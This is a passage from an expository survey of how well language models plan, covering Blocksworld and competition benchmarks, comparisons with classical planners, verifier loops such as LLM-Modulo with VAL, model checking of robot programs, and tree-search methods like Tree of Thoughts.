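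Katz and colleagues doubt that renamed problems measure language models fairly, since uninformative or misleading names may confuse a model that could otherwise plan. This objection matters for predicting how a model will do on clearly written problems, but not for testing a claim that the model is complete, because renaming a problem doesn't change its solutions.

### Baselines and budgets

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the problems are, and the best way to find out is to run strong classical planners on the same problems. The choice of planner can change the conclusion. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 problems and LAMA, the planner most earlier papers used for comparison, solved 204, so the two look equal. But Scorpion Maidu, which won the satisficing track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234.

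A planner can also lose because the tester chose one that was built or configured for another purpose. A* with an admissible heuristic spends much of its effort proving that no cheaper plan exists, which is wasted when any valid plan will do. Pyperplan, a popular program, was developed for teaching and never meant to compete. The planner's name may not be enough to identify what was run, because Fast Downward, a widely used system, contains many search algorithms and heuristics. A report should therefore give the configuration along with the time and memory limits.

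For the language model, the corresponding figures are the number of calls, retries, tools and tokens, and the time and money spent. Retries matter because a paper that reported only the success rate after several attempts would make a weak model look strong.

Coverage, the number of problems solved, also does not measure plan quality. The competition's score for satisficing planners accounts for it with a score of c\*/c for each problem, where c is the cost of the plan and c\* is the lowest known cost. If every action has the same cost, a five-step solution to the truck problem scores 3/5, because three steps are enough.

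In *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, an earlier version of their argument, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025) also advise against introducing a new planner and a new test set in the same paper, because the researchers may have fitted one to the other.

### From GPT-4 to o1

Early claims that language models could plan relied mostly on household and other common-sense tasks, where it is hard to tell planning from recall. To address this, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) provides a set of tests built on the kinds of domains used in planning competitions.

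The first results were poor. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4, the best model then available, produced valid plans about 12% of the time on average across domains. It solved 35% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and at most 14% of 200 logistics problems. The researchers also gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, and 39 solved theirs. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems raised its score only to about 20%.

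Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". GPT-4 solved 26 of the 600 problems with a solved example in the prompt and 1 without. When the names were random strings, it solved 12 with the example and none without. The researchers concluded that its successes came from matching patterns, because changing the names should not affect reasoning.

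A more forgiving test on the original Blocksworld plans dropped all preconditions and every effect that makes a fact false. About 39% of GPT-4's plans still failed because they never made the goal true, so inapplicable actions were only part of the problem.

By late 2024, ordinary language models had improved on Blocksworld but not on Mystery Blocksworld, its disguised version. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) compared ten of these models. The best, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the Blocksworld problems, and none reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld.

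OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, broke this pattern. It solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery problems. Since the Mystery names had been online for two years, the researchers made a new version with random strings as names and a full PDDL description, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of that. In the logistics domain, it solved 94% of problems with ordinary names and 52% with random ones.

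On the standard Blocksworld test, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the problems, but it solved only 23.6% of a set of 110 larger ones. These used ordinary names and had six to twenty blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. On the standard set, the model took 40 seconds per problem, while Fast Downward solved every problem in an average of 0.12 seconds. o1-preview also often returned plans for problems that had no solution, and only an external verifier could guarantee that its plans were correct.

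### Frontier models on competition problems

Corrêa and colleagues followed nearly all of this procedure with newer models and much harder problems. They used 45 problems from each of eight domains from the 2023 competition. The largest Blocksworld problem has 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps. Each prompt contained the PDDL files, a solved example from each of two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Every model had one attempt per problem and no tools.

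The table gives the number of problems solved out of 45. "Renamed" means that random strings replaced all the names of actions, facts and objects, which makes no difference to Scorpion Maidu.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
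| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools, tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

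Newer models plan much better. GPT-3.5 solved none of these problems, and GPT-4.1 solved 20, all of them with ordinary names. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in the elevator domain.

Gemini's lead over the best planner is much less secure than the progress itself, because the lead comes from a few domains with repetitive action patterns, above all Childsnack and Spanner. Without Childsnack, Gemini would have solved 201 problems and Scorpion Maidu 211. On Rovers, Gemini solved about half as many problems as Scorpion Maidu. Running the study's three planners side by side would solve at least 253 problems, because different planners did best in different domains. Adding Gemini would bring the total to at least 282, so it solves some problems that the planners miss.

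Even within a domain, a model can score high without searching. Gemini's reasoning text shows that in Blocksworld it often followed the standard recipe of unstacking everything first, which needs no search. This is a good way to plan, but a high score achieved this way is weak evidence that the model can plan in domains for which it has no recipe.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer problems with random names than with ordinary ones, a drop of 6%. The drop was 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Gemini also generated many more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so some of the differences are noise. On Transport, for example, Gemini solved four more problems with random names.

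Gemini's resilience to renaming might come partly from recognising the original domains, but there is good evidence that this is not the main explanation. In its reasoning text, Gemini regularly identified renamed versions of Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for example by noticing that something on a grid was pushing boxes. It never identified the other four domains, so its score should have fallen sharply there if its success depended on recognition. It lost seven problems out of 141 in those four, and seven out of 104 in the domains it recognised. The model may still have learned from similar problems without naming them.

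Katz and colleagues recommend holding resources equal, but this test did not. Each planner ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, and when it solved a problem, it typically did so within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the energy and time used differ by orders of magnitude. For a company that already has a correct PDDL file, an eleven-problem lead would rarely justify the extra computing resources.

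### Names chosen to cause failure

Random strings show how a model performs with typical meaningless names. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) looked for the names that would cause the most failures. Their attack program, Symbolic-Swapper, is a small language model that writes a complete set of replacement names for a domain. In each round of training, it proposes several sets, another program inserts them into a planning problem, and a reasoning model tries to solve the result. Each set receives a reward r, which is higher if the plan fails and if the new names are far in meaning from the old ones. Reinforcement learning then makes sets with above-average rewards more likely, according to (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that round. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed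 problem in the final tests was still solvable.

The tests used three easy tasks, described in ordinary prose. In two of them an agent moves around a grid, either to reach an object or to fetch a key and unlock a door. The success rates with a single prompt were:

| Task | Model | Original names | Random words | Optimised names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
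| Unlock a door | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to an object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go to an object | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

Obadinma and Zhu summarise the effect as a drop in performance of over 70%, which fits the door task well but overstates the drop on most of the others. For o4-mini on Blocksworld, optimised names lowered performance little more than random words did. Still, names optimised against one model also lowered the performance of others, and a tester who tried only random words on the door task would have rated DeepSeek-R1 as fairly robust.

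When the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess an everyday meaning for each disguised name, it recovered most of them, and it planned well once its own translations replaced the names. Its difficulty with the renamed problems seems to have come from having to interpret the names and plan at the same time. Translating the names into plain words before asking for a plan might avoid much of this difficulty.

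Obadinma and Zhu did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their results do not show how far its 231 would fall. Their method is still closer to what a guarantee requires, because completeness covers every set of names, including the most confusing one, and an average over random names does not measure performance in that case.

### What coverage leaves open

Gemini had higher coverage than Scorpion Maidu, but coverage only counts solved problems, and Gemini offers no guarantee about the ones it fails to solve. Scorpion Maidu failed on 126 problems. When a sound planner runs out of time or memory, it returns no plan, so the user knows that the problem is still open. Gemini failed on 115 problems, returning either no plan or an invalid one. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to reject the invalid plans, so the score of 245 belongs to the model and a verifier together. A user without a verifier could not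 tell which plans were valid. A larger budget is also not guaranteed to turn the model's failures into successes, whereas a complete planner will solve any solvable problem given enough time and memory.

A single score can also hide a difference between the skills that the two guarantees call for. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave eleven small open models 1,040 questions about planning problems and fitted statistical models of the kind used to analyse school examinations. The best fit had two abilities, with the probability of a correct answer given by

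p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties. Because the two factors multiply, a strong ability cannot make up for a weak one. If the factors are 0.95 and 0.2, the probability of success is 0.19.

One ability is judging whether an action is applicable, what state follows from it, and whether a plan is valid. The other is judging whether a state can ever be reached and which facts every plan must make true along the way. A sound planner needs roughly the first ability, while a complete planner needs something closer to the second. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but barely improved the second. In some runs, the models could use files to record the states they had visited and those still to explore, as breadth-first search does, but this rarely helped. The largest model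 tested had only 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for models like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Can language models plan?

People have meant several things by the claim that language models cannot plan. One is that models fail on simple, formally described problems, which was accurate in 2023 but is now false. Another is that models succeed only by exploiting familiar names. This fits GPT-4.1, which solved no renamed problems, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 231. Even so, every reasoning model that Corrêa and colleagues tested did worse without meaningful names. A third is that a model's plans come with no guarantee, and none of these scores affect that claim.

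Newer models still make mistakes on easy problems of other kinds. On the easiest level of the spatial planning puzzles in *MindTopo* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 82%, while people scored 99.9%. Its planning average across all difficulty levels was just under 50%, the highest of any model tested. These puzzles depend on spatial reasoning as well as planning, so the scores are not comparable with coverage on PDDL problems. But they suggest that a developer should measure a model on the kind of problem it will be used for, even if it has already outperformed a classical planner on other problems.

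## Checking candidate plans with an external verifier

Besides scoring tests, VAL can filter the plans a foundation model proposes. A program runs VAL on every plan and passes on only those it accepts, so users never see a plan that is invalid under the domain model. The program can also send each rejected plan back with the reason, which gives the foundation model another chance. This setup takes little work to build and makes the system sound, but completeness still depends on the foundation model proposing a valid plan whenever one exists.

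### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues named this design LLM-Modulo and described it in a general form:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a candidate plan.
2. A bank of critics examines the candidate.
3. If every hard critic accepts it, the system returns the plan.
4. If not, a controller pools the objections into a new prompt, and the model proposes another candidate.

Hard critics check correctness, for example whether every precondition holds or whether a trip stays within budget. VAL can do this for PDDL problems, and a simulator or test code can do it elsewhere. Soft critics assess style and preference. They can be language models because the plan's validity doesn't depend on them.

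Critics often need the plan in a particular format, so a translator, which may also be a language model, converts it. This can undermine the guarantee, because if the translator silently repairs a faulty step, the critic approves a different plan from the one the model wrote. The system should therefore return the version that the critic checked.

Kambhampati and colleagues have people help with the domain model and clarify the request at the start, but keep them out of the loop after that. Prompting the model repeatedly would take too much of their time. It also risks the Clever Hans effect, because a person who keeps objecting until the plan is right may have done the planning themselves. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

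### VAL on the truck problem

Suppose the model proposes the faulty truck plan mentioned earlier:

```
(drive t1 paris london)
(load p1 t1 london)
(unload p1 t1 london)
```

VAL checks it as follows.

| Action | Preconditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| drive from Paris to London | truck in Paris: true; road from Paris to London: true | the truck is now in London |
| load in London | truck in London: true; package in London: false | VAL rejects the plan |
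| unload in London | not checked | |

VAL reports that the second action cannot be executed and names the unmet precondition, (at p1 london). The controller puts this into a sentence and sends it to the model along with the failed plan.

The report is accurate, but it doesn't show how to fix the plan. The missing fact is also the problem's goal, so the model can't make it true first. It has to infer that loading comes before driving. Suppose it next proposes loading in Paris and driving to London. Both actions are applicable, but the package is still in the truck at the end, so VAL reports (at p1 london) again, this time as an unmet goal. A third candidate adds the unloading step and passes.

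VAL checks a plan quickly, even one that was hard to find, because it goes through the plan only once, looking up a few facts and changing a few others at each step.

### Sound critics, incomplete proposals

The system returns a plan only after every hard critic has accepted it. If each critic accepts only plans that meet its own requirement, and any plan that meets all the requirements is valid, then every returned plan is valid. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so the loop would be sound even if the model generated random text.

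The second condition is easy to overlook. VAL by itself checks the whole definition of a valid plan, although the domain model it uses may contain errors. When a developer assembles separate critics instead, any requirement nobody thought of goes unchecked. In a travel-planning system, Kambhampati and colleagues had the language model list the kinds of critics needed, with light human supervision. If that list had left out a constraint, the loop would have approved plans that broke it.

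The loop still can't find a valid plan that the model never proposes, so it isn't guaranteed to be complete. Feedback changes the prompt in each round, so the earlier formula for independent samples no longer applies. The chance of success may rise as the prompt gains information about earlier errors, or the model may keep repeating the same mistake. The controller can ask for candidates unlike the earlier ones, which widens the range of proposals but doesn't ensure that the model will try every possibility.

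Another option is to give the faulty plan to a planner for repair. Valmeekam and colleagues did this in their 2023 study of GPT-4, using LPG, a planner that starts from a flawed plan and removes the flaws by local search. Every repaired plan was valid. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. However, starting from GPT-4's plan produced longer final plans, at 10.8 actions against 8.5 from an empty plan. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's plans gave no advantage over an empty one. This method requires a planner that can handle the domain, and such a planner could also solve the problem without the model.

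### What the loop adds in practice

In the same study, GPT-4 attempted 50 problems from each of three domains, with up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL per problem. It found valid plans for 41 Blocksworld problems (82%), 35 logistics problems (70%) and 5 Mystery Blocksworld problems (10%). When it succeeded, it needed an average of between three and four rounds in the first two domains and seven in the third.

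Kambhampati and colleagues quote these percentages as GPT-4's performance with a verifier, but they understate it because GPT-4 had already failed all 150 problems once. In Blocksworld, it had solved 34% at the first attempt, and if the loop solves 82% of the rest, the total is about 88%. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) measured this total directly on 100 random Blocksworld problems in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* GPT-4 solved 40 in a single attempt and 88 with VAL in the loop.

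VAL works equally well on Mystery Blocksworld, so the low score there is due to the candidate plans. The same pattern appears when the problems stay the same and the models differ. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of an open reasoning model on 500 problems from five domains, with up to three rounds of feedback from VAL. The success rate rose only from 10% to 14% for the smallest model, but from 55% to 83% for the middle one and from 83% to 93% for the largest.

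A loop can also handle problems that come without a PDDL file. One travel-planning benchmark asks for itineraries that satisfy requirements written in ordinary language. With earlier prompting methods, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a success rate of only 0.7%. Kambhampati and colleagues wrote critics for budgets and other constraints and allowed ten rounds, which raised the success rate to about six times the baseline, though the system still failed on most of the trips.

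In their study of o1, Valmeekam and colleagues put the model in a loop with a verifier on their five hardest test sets. One was graph colouring, which involves giving each node of a network one of a fixed number of colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour. Costs are in 2024 dollars for the whole set.

| Test set for o1-preview | Problems | Solved alone | Solved in the loop | Rounds | Cost alone | Cost in the loop |
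|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps | 110 | 24% | 98% | 7 | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban | 55 | 13% | 44% | 7 | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 nodes | 50 | 64% | 94% | 10 | $27 | $56 |
| Travel planning | 180 | 10% | 65% | 10 | $68 | $432 |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 200 | 4% | 16% | 4 | $131 | $535 |

The total cost rose, but so did the number of problems solved. The cost per solved problem fell from about $2.00 to $1.29 in Blocksworld, stayed near $3.70 in travel planning, and rose from about $6.10 to $8.50 in Sokoban. The researchers stopped travel planning after four rounds because of the expense, so its 16% result might have improved with more rounds.

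The smaller o1-mini gained much less on the planning problems, rising from 1% to 10% in Blocksworld and from 11% to 13% in Sokoban. But a weak model can be better value when the task is easy enough for it. On a calendar-scheduling test, o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70. GPT-4o-mini, an older and much cheaper model, solved 97% for $2.48 with up to 50 rounds of checking, and the verifier had approved every schedule the loop accepted.

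The loop isn't a good replacement for a planner where one is available. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. The loop is most useful where someone can write a check but no solver is available. Stronger models might also change how the loop compares with a planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of 360 problems in the competition test, but it had only one attempt at each, so the result doesn't show how many of those problems it would solve in a loop.

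### How much the critic should explain

A critic can report only that a plan is wrong, or it can also identify the first error or list all the errors. Valmeekam and colleagues compared these levels of feedback on Blocksworld using VAL and GPT-4.

| Feedback | Solved | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt only | 40 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Valid or invalid | 37 of 50 | 5.4 |
| First error | 43 of 50 | 4.2 |
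| All errors | 43 of 50 | 4.4 |

The researchers concluded that the amount of detail in the verifier's feedback matters little. Listing every error did no better than naming only the first. Naming the first error led to six more solved problems than reporting only whether the plan was valid, but with only 50 problems in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) removed the feedback entirely. Their program repeatedly sent GPT-4 the same prompt, with no record of earlier attempts, until a sound verifier accepted an answer. This kept most or all of the improvement, so much of the loop's benefit seems to come from making several attempts and reliably recognising a correct one.

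Even with extra attempts and VAL's feedback, GPT-4 left 12 of the 100 Blocksworld problems unsolved. Either some problems were much harder for it than others, as with the make-24 puzzles, or it kept making the same errors.

### Letting the model check itself

Many tasks have no ready-made verifier, and asking the model to judge its own plan takes only another prompt. Supporters of this approach usually argue that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Stechly and colleagues doubt that this applies to language models. They argue that if a model answers by retrieving something similar from its training, the complexity of the task should make little difference.

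Experiments with GPT-4 gave good reason to doubt that language models can check their own answers. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) used graph colouring because a few lines of code can check an answer by comparing the colours at the two ends of each link. GPT-4 proposed colourings for small random graphs and judged them in separate prompts. Kambhampati and colleagues, summarising the results, report that this process did worse than GPT-4's first answers because GPT-4 failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. Stechly and colleagues added make-24 puzzles and planning problems, and found that self-checking lowered performance in almost every domain.

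In Blocksworld, the 2023 self-critique experiment found the opposite error, with GPT-4 approving invalid plans. When GPT-4 checked its own plans, the loop ended with 55 valid plans out of 100, compared with 40 from a single attempt and 88 when VAL did the checking. GPT-4 approved 92 of the 100 final plans, and 38 of those were invalid, so about four in ten approved plans would not have worked for a user. It approved 84% of the invalid final plans, but this rate probably exaggerates its leniency, because the loop stops at the first approval and most of the invalid plans that GPT-4 caught were never counted.

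How far anyone can trust an approved plan depends on the generator as well as the checker. Let v be the share of candidates that are valid, t the share of valid candidates that the checker passes, and f the share of invalid ones that it passes. The share of accepted plans that are valid is then

vt / (vt + (1 − v)f).

Suppose 30% of candidates are valid, and the checker passes 95% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it passes 285 valid plans and 70 invalid ones, so about 80% of the accepted plans are valid. More rounds would produce more accepted plans, but about one in five would still be invalid.

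The same checker does worse on harder problems, where fewer candidates are valid. If only 5% of candidates are valid, a third of the plans it accepts are valid, compared with almost 99% if 90% of candidates are valid. To reach 99.9% when 30% of candidates are valid, the checker could accept only about one in every 2,500 invalid plans. A sound verifier has f = 0, so every plan it accepts is valid, regardless of the share of candidates that are valid.

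Running the checker twice helps only if its mistakes are independent. In the 30% example, requiring two independent approvals would raise the share of approved plans that are valid to about 97%. If the checker makes the same mistakes both times, that share stays at 80%.

Reasoning models should be better checkers than GPT-4 was, because they can write out the state after every action, much as VAL does. They are certainly better at solving the same problems. In the o1 study, o1-mini solved 96% of the graph-colouring problems, while GPT-4 had solved 16%. *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025) also found reasoning models far ahead of ordinary ones, though still weak at exploring the possibilities. Because solving a problem is a different task from judging a proposed answer, the exam-style study of small open models offers more direct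 evidence. It found that size and longer reasoning both improved the ability that includes judging whether a plan is valid.

Xu and colleagues tested whether open reasoning models detect errors in their own unfinished plans. They extracted the plan implied by the reasoning at several points and checked it with VAL. When a plan contained an inapplicable action, the models changed it by the next checkpoint only 32% to 37% of the time. This is an indirect measure, since a model may detect an error and fix it later. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the result is a reason for caution about small models but provides little evidence about frontier models. A developer who wants to use a frontier model as a checker should measure t and f on plans from the intended task.

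Having a language model write the verifier's code is often better than asking a model to judge plans or writing the verifier by hand. In the travel-planning work, language models successfully wrote the code for hard critics. A person can read and test such code once, and it then applies the same rule to every plan.

### Rules about everything a plan might do

VAL checks a single sequence of actions. A robot's plan may instead be a program with loops and branches, whose behaviour depends on what the robot sees. Testing a few runs can miss the one that causes an accident. Model checking, a technique from software verification, examines every state that the program can reach. (Here "model" means the formal description of a system, not a neural network.)

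The rules for a model checker are often in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F "at some point", X "at the next step" and U "until". In Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, one rule for a driving robot is

G(pedestrian → X ¬move).

GPT-4o-mini wrote programs for a robot to turn right at an intersection. The rule was that whenever the robot sees a pedestrian, it must not issue a command to move at the next step. The system converted each program into an automaton, a map of its possible states and transitions. It combined the automaton with every possible sequence of observations, so a pedestrian could appear or vanish at any moment, and searched for a run that broke the rule.

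One program made the robot stop for a pedestrian and then drive on without checking for others. The model checker returned a counterexample in which a second pedestrian arrived after the stop. Another program passed, but this shows only that it obeys the rule. A program that never moved the robot would also pass. To establish that the plan is valid, the checker would also need a rule requiring the robot to eventually reach its goal. The proof also assumes that the robot's sensors detect every pedestrian.

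Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem meant to let developers join verified programs without checking the combination, provided that the join breaks no rule. This works for the pedestrian rule, which links each moment only to the next, but the theorem is stated for all safety rules and fails for some of them. For example, if the rule is "cross the road at most once", two programs that each cross once satisfy it separately, and the join between them may involve no crossing, yet running one after the other breaks the rule. When a rule depends on the history of the whole run, the combined program needs its own check.

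*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) adapts model checking for people who don't write logic. In one scenario, a counsellor has to escort family members to another room one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. GPT-4 extracts such rules from the user's request, translates them into temporal logic, and turns them back into English for the user to confirm. A model checker then tests GPT-4's plan against the rules, and GPT-4 gets up to three attempts.

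In VeriPlan, a person confirms the rules, but language models still do much of the translation. The user approves an English sentence, which could differ from the formula behind it, and a language model also translates the plan into the checker's format. Sliders let the user make each rule stricter or looser. The system tests looser rules less often and can label a plan valid even if the plan breaks one, though it tells the user about the violation. "Valid" is therefore a weaker label in VeriPlan than in VAL. Twelve people tried the system and rated plan quality higher with all its features than with GPT-4 alone. The study measured their impressions, so it doesn't show how many more plans were correct.

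### Checking before the model has finished

A reasoning model may find a valid plan and then talk itself out of it, or spend thousands of tokens building on an early mistake. SafeInferCom, the system that Xu and colleagues developed, runs VAL while the model is still reasoning. It watches for words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. There it pauses the model, saves its exact state, and has it write out the plan implied by its reasoning so far. What happens next depends on VAL's verdict:

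- If the plan is valid, the system stops and returns it.
- If every action is applicable but the goal is not yet true, the model continues.
- If an action is inapplicable, the system adds VAL's diagnosis to the reasoning.
- If the same kind of error persists for three checks in a row, it tells the model to rethink its approach.

In about 88% of 128 sampled checkpoints, the extracted plan matched a human reading of the reasoning. A bad extraction can waste effort or trigger misleading feedback, but it can't make an invalid plan pass, because the system returns the same plan that VAL checked.

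The researchers compared this method with ordinary feedback after each complete plan, on the 500 problems mentioned earlier.

| Model size | One attempt | Feedback after each plan | Checks during reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 10% | 14% | 14% | 20% |
| 14 billion | 55% | 83% | 78% | 91% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 93% | 93% | 98% |

Checks during reasoning did about as well as feedback afterwards for two of the models and slightly worse for the third. Combining the two methods worked best and used fewer tokens than feedback alone. For the largest model, it also cut the average time per problem from 151 to 116 seconds. Fast Downward solved all 500 problems.

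Models abandoned good plans mainly in one domain, the elevator problem Miconic. The largest model had reached a valid plan at some checkpoint in 27 of its 32 failures there, compared with only 2 of its 54 failures in the other four domains. The method requires control over the program that runs the model, which customers of a commercial service usually lack.

### Training on plans that passed

A verifier can also help improve the model. A system generates many plans, keeps those that pass the verifier, and trains the model on them without human labels. Yang and colleagues collected 100 robot programs that satisfied their driving rules and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them. On new driving tasks, the share of programs that satisfied the rules rose to nearly 100%.

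That is a large gain, but nothing checks the trained model's programs unless the verifier stays in place. The test also can't rule out a substantial error rate on other tasks. The researchers generated 20 programs per task for different robots. Even if all 20 had passed, the true failure rate could still have been up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

A language model trained on valid plans can still produce invalid ones, as PlanGPT shows. Its developers trained it from scratch, with a separate version for each planning domain, on valid plans that LPG had produced for 70,000 problems. In *A complementary study on PlanGPT*, Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier (2026) ran it on competition problems from seven domains and checked the results with VAL. On average, 79% of its plans were valid, while Fast Downward with a fast greedy search solved 88% of the problems. PlanGPT did much better than the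 greedy search on Floortile (97% against 34%) but much worse in logistics (43% against 100%).

If the checker from the earlier example selected the training plans, about one in five would be invalid, and the model would learn from those as well. With a sound verifier, training can reduce the number of attempts needed, while the final check still rejects invalid plans. If training raised the share of valid candidates from 30% to 90%, the average number of independent attempts per accepted plan would fall from 3.3 to 1.1.

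## Running a search in which the model proposes the steps

A verifier checks a plan after the model has written it, so one early mistake can waste all the work that follows. Another design builds the plan one step at a time and keeps several unfinished plans, as breadth-first search does. The model proposes next steps and estimates which are promising, while an ordinary program stores the tree of possibilities and decides where to continue. This gives the system a record of untried options, which a model reasoning on its own lacks. Whether the system is sound or complete depends on which jobs the model does.

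### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version in *Tree of Thoughts*. A thought is a piece of text that forms one step towards a solution. In make-24 puzzles, or the Game of 24, a thought is one line of arithmetic. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player might write 13 − 9 = 4 (leaving 4, 4 and 10), then 10 − 4 = 6 (leaving 4 and 6), then 4 × 6 = 24.

The search on these puzzles has three rounds, one for each line of arithmetic. In each round:

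1. The model lists possible next lines for every partial solution.
2. In separate prompts, it rates each result as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times over.
3. The program keeps the five results with the best ratings and discards the rest.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of states at each level. Yao and colleagues tested it with GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles. A single attempt with written reasoning succeeded 4% of the time, and at least one of 100 such attempts was correct on 49% of the puzzles. Beam search solved 45% when it kept one state per level and 74% when it kept five. About 60% of the single attempts went wrong in their first line, which helps explain why keeping alternatives helped so much.

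### Using the model as a simulator

A planner also needs to know which state each action leads to. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model to predict this as well. Its system, RAP, gives the model the current arrangement of blocks and an action, and the model writes the new arrangement.

RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps. It follows the tree down to a leaf, adds new states below it, plays out one continuation to the end, and uses the reward to update the estimated value of every action on the path. On the way down, it picks the action a in state s with the highest value of

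Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)).

Q is the action's estimated value, N(s) and N(s, a) count earlier visits to the state and uses of the action, and w sets how much the search favours less-used actions. Suppose w is 1 and the search has visited a state 100 times, using one action 90 times and another 10 times. If their estimated values are 0.8 and 0.5, the formula gives 1.03 and 1.18, so the search tries the second action. Unlike beam search, this method can always return to an action that looked poor at first.

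RAP, running on Meta's LLaMA-33B, solved an average of 64% of Blocksworld problems that take two, four or six steps, while having the model write a single chain of reasoning solved almost none.

Other variants change the structure or the search algorithm. The survey *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025) describes Graph of Thoughts, which can merge several partial solutions into one, and ToolChain\*, which combines a language model with A\* search.

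### Where the guarantees are lost

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) divides these systems into a proposal mechanism, an evaluation mechanism, a goal test and a search strategy. This division helps trace each lost guarantee to the part responsible.

Soundness can fail when the model predicts states. Suppose that in the truck problem the model predicts that driving from Paris to London moves both the truck and the package, although the package is still on the ground in Paris. The program adds (London, London) to its queue, the goal test passes, and the search returns the one-step plan "drive to London". Even a correct goal test would accept this plan, because it checks a state that the model predicted wrongly. Running the plan through VAL would expose the error. Sharon notes that RAP's Blocksworld search also tests the goal against a state that the language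 model maintains. If the model also judges whether it has reached the goal, it can accept an invalid plan even when every predicted state is right.

Completeness can fail in more ways. The model may never propose loading the package. A narrow beam may drop the only route to the goal, as breadth-first search did earlier when it kept one state per round. Wrongly labeling one state "impossible" can remove a whole branch. A limit of two steps rules out the three-step plan however good the model is. Any of these losses may be permanent, because the program usually keeps no list of what it has dropped.

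Working with text causes two further problems. The model's proposals are partly random, so expanding the same state twice can give different successors, whereas most completeness proofs assume that a state always has the same successors. Many of these systems also identify a state by the sequence of thoughts that led to it. Loading a package onto a truck and unloading it again then counts as reaching a new state, even though the truck and package are back where they started, so a depth-first search without a step limit could repeat these two steps forever.

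### Restoring the guarantees one part at a time

Each failure has a repair that takes a job away from the model or limits the damage a wrong answer can do.

| Job | What can go wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next state | an invented state makes an invalid plan look valid | a simulator computes the state |
| Testing the goal | the model approves an unfinished plan or rejects a finished one | code compares the state with the goal |
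| Proposing actions | the model leaves out a necessary action | code adds every other applicable action |
| Rating states | the program discards a state on the way to the goal | ratings set the order, and low-rated states stay in the queue |
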